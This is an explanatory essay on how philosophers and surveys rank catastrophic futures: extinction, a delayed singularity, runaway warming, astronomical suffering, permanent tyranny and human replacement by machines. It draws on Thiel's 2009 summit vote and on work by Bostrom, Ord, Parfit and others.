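# The worst possible future: how extinction, a delayed singularity and climate change are ranked

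## A 2009 vote on the worst future, and what a ranking can mean

Philosophers, futurists and students of risk disagree about which possible future would be the worst for humanity. Two common answers are human extinction and climate change. A less familiar answer, mostly from people in or near the technology industry, is a *singularity* that comes too late. The singularity is the point at which machines or enhanced minds surpass humans in every intellectual respect and change becomes too fast to foresee. Those who fear its delay expect it to solve most of the problems that now threaten people.

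All of these answers were among the seven scenarios that Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, listed at the start of his talk at the fourth annual Singularity Summit in New York on 4 October 2009. He asked the audience to raise their hands for the one that worried them most. The summit's host was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that worked on how to make smarter-than-human machines friendly to people. Ronald Bailey, who was there, estimated the vote in *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, his report on the weekend for Reason magazine. A live blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, made separate estimates for five of the seven scenarios.

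| Scenario | Reason | The New Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity happens and robots kill everyone | 5% | about 10% |
| Terrorists release something more virulent than smallpox and Ebola combined | 30% | 30% |
| "Grey goo" (runaway nanotechnology) eats all organic matter | 5% | no figure |
| A nuclear war between Israel and Iran goes global | 25% | 20% |
| A one-world totalitarian state arises | 10% | 15% |
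| Runaway global warming | 5% | no figure |
| The singularity takes too long to happen | 30% | 30% |

A late singularity tied with bioterrorism for first place in both counts, and in Bailey's count it drew six times as many raised hands as runaway warming. Thiel then told the audience that a late singularity was also his answer because, he said, rich countries cannot meet their obligations without fast growth.

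The vote is not very good evidence of what the audience thought, let alone anyone else. Nobody seems to have counted the hands. Two observers estimated the shares by eye, and one's figure for killer robots was twice the other's. Bailey's seven figures add up to 110 per cent, and the blogger's five add up to 105, so either both men overestimated or some people voted more than once. The second is quite possible because, according to the account in The New Atlantis, Thiel asked people to indicate which scenarios they were worried about, which allows several answers. If the audience understood the question that way, the 30 per cent were people who counted a late singularity among their worries, not necessarily people who ranked it first. The same account records laughter and applause at the last option, so some people may have raised their hands for it as a joke.

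The makeup of the audience probably also affected the vote. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, for Forbes, that a weekend ticket cost $498 and that more than 800 people attended. Two were hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the singularity vital to their long-term investments. A late singularity can only frighten someone who expects a singularity and wants one, and such people were far more common in this audience than elsewhere. Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the subject, so a vote among his colleagues would presumably have gone differently.

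The audience showed some independence, though. When another speaker predicted artificial general intelligence (a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability) in about ten years, most of the listeners disagreed, again by a show of hands, according to Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009*. The institute existed because its staff feared hostile machines, yet only 5 to 10 per cent of the audience picked the scenario in which machines kill everyone. The vote shows only that a fair number of people who had thought about the future more than most were willing to say in public that delay worried them.

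### Severity, probability and priority

A third witness remembered a different question. Notaro (2009), in *Singularity Summit Coverage*, a report for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote that Thiel asked which of seven threats to humanity's existence was "the greatest and most likely to happen". The greatest threat and the most likely one may not be the same, and a person who thinks they differ has no way to answer. Bailey's version, "most worried about", avoids this problem but is vaguer, because worry depends on how bad a threat would be, how likely it is, and often whether anyone is doing anything about it.

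Three different orders of the same outcomes lie behind these wordings.

- A **severity ranking** orders outcomes by how bad each would be if it happened.
- A **probability ranking** orders them by how likely each is.
- A **priority ranking** orders them by how much effort each deserves now.

Notaro's own vote shows how easily the three can be confused. He raised his hand for the late singularity and insisted he was serious, because he thought an explosion of intelligence could deal with most of the world's other problems, including war, greed, population growth and global warming. That reasoning is closer to a claim about priority, that people should work on what would fix the other problems, than to a claim that waiting would in itself be worse than a world war.

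People usually combine the first two orders using *expected value*, which is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A one per cent chance of losing 1,000 units of something therefore has the same expected value as a certain loss of 10. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes probability here to mean the degree of belief that a reasonable observer should have on the available evidence. He gives the example of an empty cave that is still unsafe for someone outside who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. It makes sense for that person to stay out if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit. Similarly, a catastrophe from some future technology may have no track record from which to measure its probability, but that does not make the probability zero. It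 does mean that two careful people can estimate it very differently.

An example with invented figures shows how one person can rank the same outcomes in three different ways. Suppose Maria is considering three outcomes: human extinction, a singularity that comes decades later than it could have, and severe warming that humanity survives. She gives each a probability and a harm score on her own scale. She also has a fixed sum of money, and believes that spending it on preventing any one outcome would cut that outcome's probability by a tenth.

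| Outcome | Harm if it happens | Probability | Expected loss | Expected loss the money would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Late singularity | 100 | 30% | 30 | 3 |
| Severe warming | 20 | 60% | 12 | 1.2 |

Maria says that extinction would be the worst future, that warming is the most likely, and that her money should go towards hastening the singularity. She has not contradicted herself, because each answer ranks by a different measure. But three journalists who each heard only one answer could write three incompatible headlines.

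The last column depends on more than the size of the danger. Suppose Maria learns that her money would remove only a fiftieth of the probability of a late singularity, perhaps because large companies already spend so much on the technology. The 3 falls to 0.6 and warming becomes her top priority. Her view of how bad and how likely each outcome is has not changed, so the late singularity still carries the largest expected loss. For this reason *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes three factors besides the scale of a problem: how neglected it is, how solvable it is, and how well the person suits the work. Because personal fit counts, a virologist and an economist could agree on every fact and every value and still rank their priorities differently.

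The first column differs from the others because no measurement will settle it. As Bostrom points out, a risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so its seriousness depends on a standard of evaluation chosen beforehand. Maria presumably counted a great many future lives when she gave extinction 1,000. Someone who left those out might give it 60, and would then rank a late singularity as worse than extinction while accepting all her probabilities.

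Ordinary opinion polls offer some evidence that the wording of the question matters this much in practice. For decades American pollsters have asked what the most important problem facing the country today is, and in recent years few people have answered with global warming or the environment. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, asked about the most serious problem the world will face in the future if nothing is done to stop it, and found more concern about both. The new wording is close to a request for a severity ranking, since it tells people to imagine that nobody acts. It also replaces the country with the world and today with the future, so the result cannot show which changes raised the level of concern.

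A question about priority has to mention effort. Stanford University researchers reported a survey question that asked how much effort the federal government should put into serious problems that the world will face if nothing is done to stop them. About 76 per cent of Americans wanted a lot or a great deal. Their answers still don't amount to a ranking, because people could ask for a great deal of effort on everything.

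### Singularity, superintelligence and catastrophe

The scenarios on Thiel's list need clearer definitions before anyone can rank them. The modern sense of "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had in mind a feedback loop in which minds greater than human ones speed up technical progress, including the creation of still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He thought the first such minds might be computers, large networks, people closely joined to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the singularity more plainly as the creation of creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension",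 or our becoming such creatures ourselves.

Fast technical progress alone does not meet that test. Vinge said that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. Notaro, by contrast, was willing to count "just the implementation and acceleration of science and technology" as a singularity. Some people who raised their hands for the last option may therefore have been expressing a much more ordinary worry about slow innovation in general.

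A *superintelligence* is an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The idea is older than the word. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. So neither "singularity" nor "superintelligence" implies a good or bad outcome, and Thiel's list includes both. In its first scenario the singularity kills everyone, and in its last the harm is having to wait for it. Thiel spoke of the "good singularity" when he explained his choice.

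An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A *global catastrophe* harms most of the world and can cause just as much suffering to the people who live through it, but it leaves humanity able to recover. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which set out the idea of existential risk, gives a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade as examples of disasters that humanity could endure, and adds that this does not make them acceptable.

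In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, the philosopher Greaves (2023) gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. First, extinction will come eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. Second, some futures without extinction seem about as bad. Her examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small remnant lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

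Two of those examples resemble scenarios on Thiel's list, a one-world totalitarian state and runaway global warming, but he did not say how long either would last. A world dictatorship is a global catastrophe if it falls after ten years and an existential catastrophe if it never falls, so two people in the audience could have had different outcomes in mind when they decided whether to raise a hand. Even people living under such a regime might not know which kind of catastrophe it was, since, as Greaves notes, they could not be certain that it would last.

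"Takes too long" is just as vague. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known speaker at the summit, expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2029, while Myers reported that others thought it would take another 40 to 100 years. A voter who agreed with Kurzweil might have called 2060 too late, and one who expected a longer wait might have called it early. The phrase could also cover a singularity that never comes. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the capabilities that are physically possible, as an existential catastrophe, but a thirty-year wait is not one.

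## Extinction, stagnation, delay and futures worse than extinction

Most later work on these outcomes starts from the definitions in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorts risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal because its victims either die or permanently lose most of their chance of living the kind of life they want. An existential risk is global and terminal. Moderate global warming counts as global but endurable, like a thinner ozone layer or a worldwide recession, because humanity could recover or cope.

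### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds and took two of their names from a poem by T. S. Eliot. His definitions refer to a *posthuman* society, whose members have used technology to live much longer and gain much greater mental and physical abilities.

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | An all-out nuclear war |
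| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never become posthuman | A stable world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman society arises but achieves only a very small part of what was possible and desirable | A single human mind, copied into a computer, makes itself superhuman and shuts everyone else out |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value | Competition eliminates every kind of mind that spends resources on anything unproductive |

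Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. Runaway global warming came last, below an asteroid impact. He meant a self-reinforcing process like the one that may have heated Venus to about 450 °C, and he hoped people would have the technology to counteract it before it became truly dangerous.

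This list ranks risks by probability, so it doesn't show that Bostrom thought runaway warming was a milder way to die out than nuclear war. Every bang ends with the same loss. He presented the order as a starting point for discussion and based it on his own judgement, not calculations.

The paper treats stagnation as a lesser worry. Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let the possibility dominate their thinking. He added that crunches would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. Someone who believes it already has, as Thiel does, could therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still worry more about stagnation than Bostrom did.

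### A wait of eighty years

Bostrom discussed delay at the end of his section on shrieks. Many people now alive strongly want not to die, at least not yet, and would like the chance to become posthuman. Someone could therefore argue that much of a posthuman world's desirability depends on including as many of these people as possible. If so, a transition that comes after almost all of them have died is a shriek, however well it goes, because the new world lacks much of what would have made it desirable.

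He allowed for two exceptions. A breakthrough in life extension might let people live long enough, or large numbers might use cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. If "desirable" refers specially to the people currently alive, he wrote, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later would be "a major existential risk" without either exception. On the same assumption, he added in a footnote, the roughly 150,000 deaths that occurred worldwide each day were already part of an ongoing disaster, potentially an existential one.

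The passage claims only that people who hold a certain view of value should regard an eighty-year delay as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom said that the "if" in the passage carried "a profound axiological problem", that is, a problem about what is good or bad, and he did not try to solve it.

That view is close to the *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On the rival *total view*, every worthwhile life counts equally, including lives that exist only if we bring them about. An eighty-year delay would then mean eighty fewer years of a better world, but the people who eventually live in that world would count as much as those who died waiting.

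The delay is also hard to call existential, because the loss would have to be permanent and drastic. In this example, humanity has lost very little after eighty years, and only particular people have lost their chance. If that were enough, everyone alive in 1850 also suffered an existential catastrophe, since they all died before any such transition. A defender of the passage could accept this and say that earlier generations did suffer such a disaster but had no means of preventing it. Or the defender could drop the word "existential" and say that billions of avoidable deaths would be terrible. The second reply seems better to me only in that it loses nothing of moral importance, since the deaths are just as bad whether or not we call them existential.

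### The classes of 2013 and an endless plateau

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom replaced the four kinds with classes based on *technological maturity*, his term for a capacity to produce goods and control nature that is close to the physically feasible maximum.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** civilisation collapses and never recovers, collapses again and again, or levels off short of maturity.
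- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Delay has no class of its own in that paper, and Bostrom even described a delay of several million years there as "brief", which makes sense only in comparison with the immense time a civilisation might last. If "several" means three million, an eighty-year wait is less than a thirty-thousandth of a brief delay. Under the condition from 2002, the wait could still count as flawed realisation if someone thought a mature civilisation dismally flawed because it arrived after everyone now alive had died.

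Permanent stagnation raises a different problem, because some stagnant futures sound pleasant. In a 2007 talk, Vinge described several futures without a singularity, although he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. These futures begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write software that makes good use of ever more powerful computers. Large automation projects fail, demand for better hardware falls, and manufacturers stop improving it. Vinge imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around old people's homes, asking where the singularity is. Wars and environmental threats remain in these futures, and he thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse.

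He then sketched three ways history could continue over tens of thousands of years. In "A Return to MADness", rival powers return to the Cold War stand-off of mutual assured destruction, which may end in a nuclear exchange. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down or set it back, and it recovers each time. This closely resembles the repeated collapses in Bostrom's second class. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living, and people have thousands of years to work through the insights that earlier generations were too hurried to notice.

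In Vinge's telling, the Golden Age is a delay rather than permanent stagnation, and a short delay by the standard of the 2013 paper. He thought it reasonable to expect that the species would become "something greater" after 20,000 or 50,000 years, even without a singularity. If people instead stayed as they are forever, the future as a whole would count as an existential catastrophe, though the first 50,000 years could be exactly the same.

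A defender of Bostrom's definition might compare this with a person's death. If two people live identical lives until the age of twenty, and one then dies while the other lives to eighty, the early death is still a great misfortune. The comparison isn't perfect, because the person who dies at twenty loses years he would have wanted, whereas the inhabitants of an endless Golden Age may want nothing more than they have.

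People can also fear a plateau without caring about posthumans. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, since the Earth changes, human technology can do terrible damage, and even good planning eventually fails. Because the worst disasters could kill everyone, he recommended self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth. Someone who agrees with him may want more technology only so that comfortable life can continue.

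### Whose idea of potential?

In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give the example of a plateau in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that hard to accept.

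They attribute this to a contested ideal in the definition, which they trace to a set of beliefs they call the techno-utopian approach. The approach combines transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human limits; total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of well-being across all lives; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run. Someone who rejects these beliefs may not see a long, fair and unspectacular human future as a tragedy.

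Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that such beliefs are unusual. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, and the respondents' median age was in the early thirties. The second survey covers people who had joined a transhumanist organisation, so it is weak evidence of how many outsiders would agree with them. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows that number. They also grant that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but argue that researchers shouldn't rely on one such view when they advise on risks that everyone shares.

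The most direct reply comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he takes to be all the futures open to humanity, and doesn't tie that potential to technological maturity. Ord wants people first to reduce the risks to a safe level and only then to hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. On this view, someone can think a permanent plateau is bad without wanting posthumans, because it removes options that later generations might have wanted.

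Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot tell whether they have reached safety until they know which losses would count. Calling a future a dystopia already requires a judgement about what is good. They add that Ord's last chapter dwells on expansion into space. He also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, they say, although someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not. But they accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could destroy many futures that people with quite different values would think good.

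Ord's reply seems to work well for a plateau that people cannot leave, but less well for one they choose. Suppose every generation in the Golden Age considers further technology, decides against it and leaves its children free to decide differently. Humanity then keeps its potential but chooses not to use it. This may not be a catastrophe on Ord's definition, but it is one under Bostrom's second class, because humanity never reaches technological maturity.

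Bostrom's defenders can also answer that two outcomes can belong to one class without being equally bad. Maria from the earlier example could call both extinction and an endless plateau existential catastrophes and still give extinction a harm score of 1,000 and the plateau 50. But Bostrom's rule of thumb in 2002 did not make that distinction. It was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", which he defined as any outcome without an existential disaster. A policy that replaced a likely extinction with a likely Golden Age that never ended would gain nothing by that rule, which is odd. Bostrom did say that the rule was not absolute.

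Another criticism is that the definition leaves out too much. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom should have recognised genocide as a threat to the whole species, whereas his grid treats it as terminal only for its victims. Those who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human and install a new one, which looks like a permanent limit on humanity's potential. This argument depends on counting the variety of human lives as part of that potential, which Bostrom's definition neither requires nor forbids.

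### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Some writers think the worst future is one in which enormous numbers of beings live and suffer, because a dead planet contains no suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define *s-risks* (suffering risks) as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean large relative to the future suffering that people should expect anyway and could do something about. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) instead uses past suffering as the comparison, defining an s-risk as one that would bring vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far.

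DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, distinguishes three sources of s-risks. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other aim. For instance, a superintelligent machine might simulate vast numbers of people to learn how humans would behave in a conflict, and those simulated people might be able to suffer. Agential s-risks come from deliberate harm, such as a threat carried out during a war. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent.

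Baumann answers the complaint that these scenarios are far-fetched by arguing that suffering on this scale could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be considerable even if each is unlikely. If ten independent scenarios each had a probability of 2 per cent, the chance that at least one would happen would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the probabilities chosen. Ten scenarios at one in a million each would add up to about one in a hundred thousand. Baumann's more concrete evidence is factory farming, in which people adopted the cheapest way to produce meat although it caused immense suffering to animals.

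The case for ranking some futures below extinction has two premises. Some lives contain so much suffering that it would be better if nobody lived them, and a future could contain enough of those lives to outweigh everything good in it. Anyone who accepts both premises should agree that an empty universe would be better than such a future.

An s-risk is not necessarily worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor themselves give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The number of victims makes it an s-risk, but there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and many people would think such a future far better than none.

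How someone judges it depends on an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Let *H* be the amount of happiness that a person expects the future to contain, *S* the amount of suffering, and *w* the number of units of happiness that it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The expected value of the future is

*H* − *wS*,

so the future is better than nothing only if *H*/*S* is greater than *w*. Suppose that *H* is 100 and *S* is 5. For someone who weighs the two equally, *w* is 1 and the future is worth 95. For someone who thinks that it takes 30 units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, the future is worth −50, and extinction would avoid a loss. These two people agree completely about what will happen.

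Althaus and Gloor concede that if happiness and suffering get equal weight, expected happiness is probably greater than expected suffering, and plausibly much greater. They say most of this happiness comes from a few unlikely but extremely good futures, so a typical future is less likely to be good than the average suggests. They reject as overconfident the million-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering that some effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) had privately estimated to them. Nobody has measured these ratios, and it isn't clear how anyone could, since there is no agreed unit for happiness or suffering.

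The main objection to putting s-risks first is therefore that suffering does not deserve so much extra weight. People who reject the extra weight can still want to prevent s-risks, but will usually think it more important that humanity has a future. Another objection is that people care at least a little about suffering and better technology should make it easier to avoid. Baumann thinks this argument has some merit but doubts that it is enough. Efficient methods can be cruel, as factory farming is, and benevolence does not prevent deliberate harm. A much larger population might also contain more suffering in total even if a smaller share of its members suffered.

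Brian Tomasik, who did much to introduce the idea of s-risks, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it. *Omelas and Space Colonization*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, compares colonisation with Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and calls even that comparison too charitable. Total suffering could increase even in a future where almost everyone is happy, because more beings can mean more of both happiness and suffering. Extinction looks better only if one also judges that the happiness doesn't compensate for the suffering.

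These writers rank some futures as worse than extinction, but none concludes that people should work towards it. They give priority to making the future better if there is one. Althaus and Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets on possible futures, some wonderful and some dreadful, and advise those who care most about suffering to reduce the number of dreadful tickets. Tomasik would let others pursue their plans for space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

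### Tyranny without end

Bostrom's 2002 scheme places a world dictatorship in either of two categories. It is a crunch if it permanently stops people from becoming posthuman, perhaps with surveillance or mind control that makes rebellion impossible. It is a shriek if it rules a posthuman world and allows only a very small part of the good possible there. A small group might establish this second kind of regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

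Neither definition requires the subjects to be miserable. Bostrom's example of the crunch is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content because the state has bred, trained and drugged them to be. The claim that endless tyranny is worse than extinction assumes a much crueller regime, under which most people have lives worse than no life at all. It also assumes that the regime lasts long enough, or grows large enough, for their suffering to outweigh any good that came before it or could come after it.

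One reason to take that possibility seriously is the history of Hitler and Stalin, which the Center for Reducing Suffering cites as evidence of what powerful people with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits can do. The Center says such people make deliberate s-risks worse. A dictator who can control large numbers of minds and never has to fear death or defeat could do more harm than Hitler or Stalin did.

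One objection to ranking a lasting tyranny as worse than extinction is that tyrannies can end, while extinction is permanent. A regime that looks permanent may last only two hundred years, and the people who come after it can build something good. Someone who believes this should prefer a small chance of recovery to none, unless the suffering before it would be too great. The objection is much weaker if technology can make a regime secure against revolt, succession struggles and outside enemies. We can learn little about that from past dictatorships, since none of them had such technology or ruled the whole world.

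Most people under past tyrannies also seem to have wanted to go on living, which suggests that they still found something of value in their lives. But this doesn't prove that their lives were worth living, because people strongly fear death and many hoped that the regime would end.

### Human extinction with machine heirs

Humans could disappear and leave behind machines that think, feel and continue civilisation, which some futurists regard as succession. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, to whom people would eventually hand over the world. On this view, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* need not destroy what matters most.

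The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if humans can create artificial beings with better lives than their own, they should arrange their own extinction so that the planet's resources can support those beings. His premise is that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He argues that people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, and that these beings could have better lives than humans.

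One objection is that the machines might not feel anything, even if they spoke and built as if they did, and then nobody would be there to enjoy the result. Baumann notes that several leading theories of consciousness allow machines to be sentient in principle. He also describes a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do the same work, and asks at what point the brain would stop being sentient. The difficulty of answering doesn't show that any particular machine has experiences, and a mistake about this would be permanent.

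Even machines that could feel at first might lose that ability. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom describes how artificial minds could copy themselves almost instantly and therefore evolve much faster than people. Minds that spent time on play or other unproductive pleasures would be outcompeted by those that did not, and the successful activities might eventually involve no consciousness. He thought a single authority, perhaps a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might have to change the conditions of competition to prevent this.

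Shiller's premise that the end of the human line would be a small sacrifice is also open to dispute. People who want children and grandchildren, or want human languages and traditions to continue, would not consider it small. They may prefer their own kind for the same sort of reason that parents prefer their own children, without believing that human lives are objectively superior. For anyone who accepts that the machines would have good lives, the central question is whether this partiality is justified or only a prejudice.

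Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings, so if humans die out but leave intelligent heirs, whether this counts as one depends on what the heirs are like. If they are conscious, flourish and carry civilisation to its full potential, human extinction is not an existential catastrophe. If a badly programmed machine kills everyone and fills the solar system with calculating equipment, it is one, even though something intelligent survives. Bostrom has even suggested that permanently ruling out the transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe, although that transformation could itself mean the end of *Homo sapiens*.

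Cremer and Kemp would rather define extinction in terms of the existing species. Researchers can ask living people what they want from the future, but they can't ask posthumans or machines that don't yet exist. The disappearance of humans would then count as extinction even if posthumans or machines succeeded them. How bad it would be is left as a separate question, so the definition doesn't assume that a machine civilisation would make up for the loss.

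How machines replace humans also matters. They could do it without killing anyone, by waiting until the last humans have died in comfort. If they instead kill eight billion people in order to begin earlier, the happy civilisation that follows does not change what happened to the victims.

### Extinction as no loss

Other thinkers deny that the absence of people would be a loss, even if nothing replaced them. The philosopher David Benatar gives the best-known argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Pain is bad and pleasure is good for people who exist. But Benatar argues that if someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of their pleasure is not bad because nobody is deprived of it.

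Benatar argues that the pain in an ordinary life is a disadvantage compared with never existing, while the pleasure is no advantage, because missing it would not have been bad. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. He does not defend killing, which harms people who already exist, and he accepts that the last generation might suffer badly as society shrank.

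Benatar's critics mostly attack the difference he sees between absent pain and absent pleasure. They ask why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss it, if the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit. And if missing pleasure doesn't matter because nobody is there to miss it, then missing pain arguably shouldn't matter either. Treating the two alike removes the conclusion that every life is a harm. Benatar replies that the difference explains common beliefs, such as that people have a duty not to create a child who would live in agony but no duty to create a happy one. Others explain those beliefs differently. His argument also implies that even a long and joyful life is a harm if it contains a single moment of pain, which strikes many people as a reason to reject one of its premises.

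Bostrom acknowledged a view of this kind in 2002. He wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. His account of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

People can reject Benatar's pessimism and still think that the loss of future generations is no part of what makes extinction wrong. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. On her account, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be a terrible wrong to its victims. This objection would not apply if humanity died out because everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result.

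## Why counting all future lives puts extinction first

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the loss of future generations would be by far the worst part of extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people now alive
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank these in that order, from best to worst, so he asked how far apart they are. He predicted that most people would see the larger gap between peace and the first war, where nearly all the deaths are. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors as well would add only 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the gap between the two wars was very much larger.

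Parfit's reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion more. Nearly all of human history can still take place if the 80 million survivors rebuild, but not if nobody survives. Bostrom estimated in a 2013 paper that a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. The 7.92 billion deaths in the first war are less than a millionth of that number. Parfit added that people could agree with him without adding up happiness, since someone who cares mainly about science, art or moral progress may also think that most of what matters lies ahead.

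The comparison depends on the survivors' prospects. Suppose humanity's future is worth *V* if there is peace, and the survivors of the first war have a probability *q* of recovering completely. Leaving aside the deaths themselves, the gap between peace and the first war is (1 − *q*)*V*, and the gap between the two wars is *qV*. The second gap is larger only if recovery is more likely than not, and it is nine times larger if *q* is 90 per cent. Someone who thinks recovery is unlikely could share all of Parfit's values and still think the gap between peace and the first war is larger.

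### How the public judges the gaps

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and didn't specify that the catastrophe was a nuclear war. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

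The researchers tested this on 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each participant saw one version of the outcomes. The table gives the percentage who thought the gap between 80 and 100 per cent was greater.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
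| Standard wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least under the standard wording. The percentages leave out people who didn't give the expected ranking. They made up 17 per cent of the British group given the standard wording, but 34 of the 99 students. The American result for sterility could also be due to chance.

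Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims. The zebra version was meant to weaken that feeling, and more people then chose the second gap. The researchers also think that people neglect the distant future unless reminded of it. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit, so more thought might change some answers, though a correlation can't establish that.

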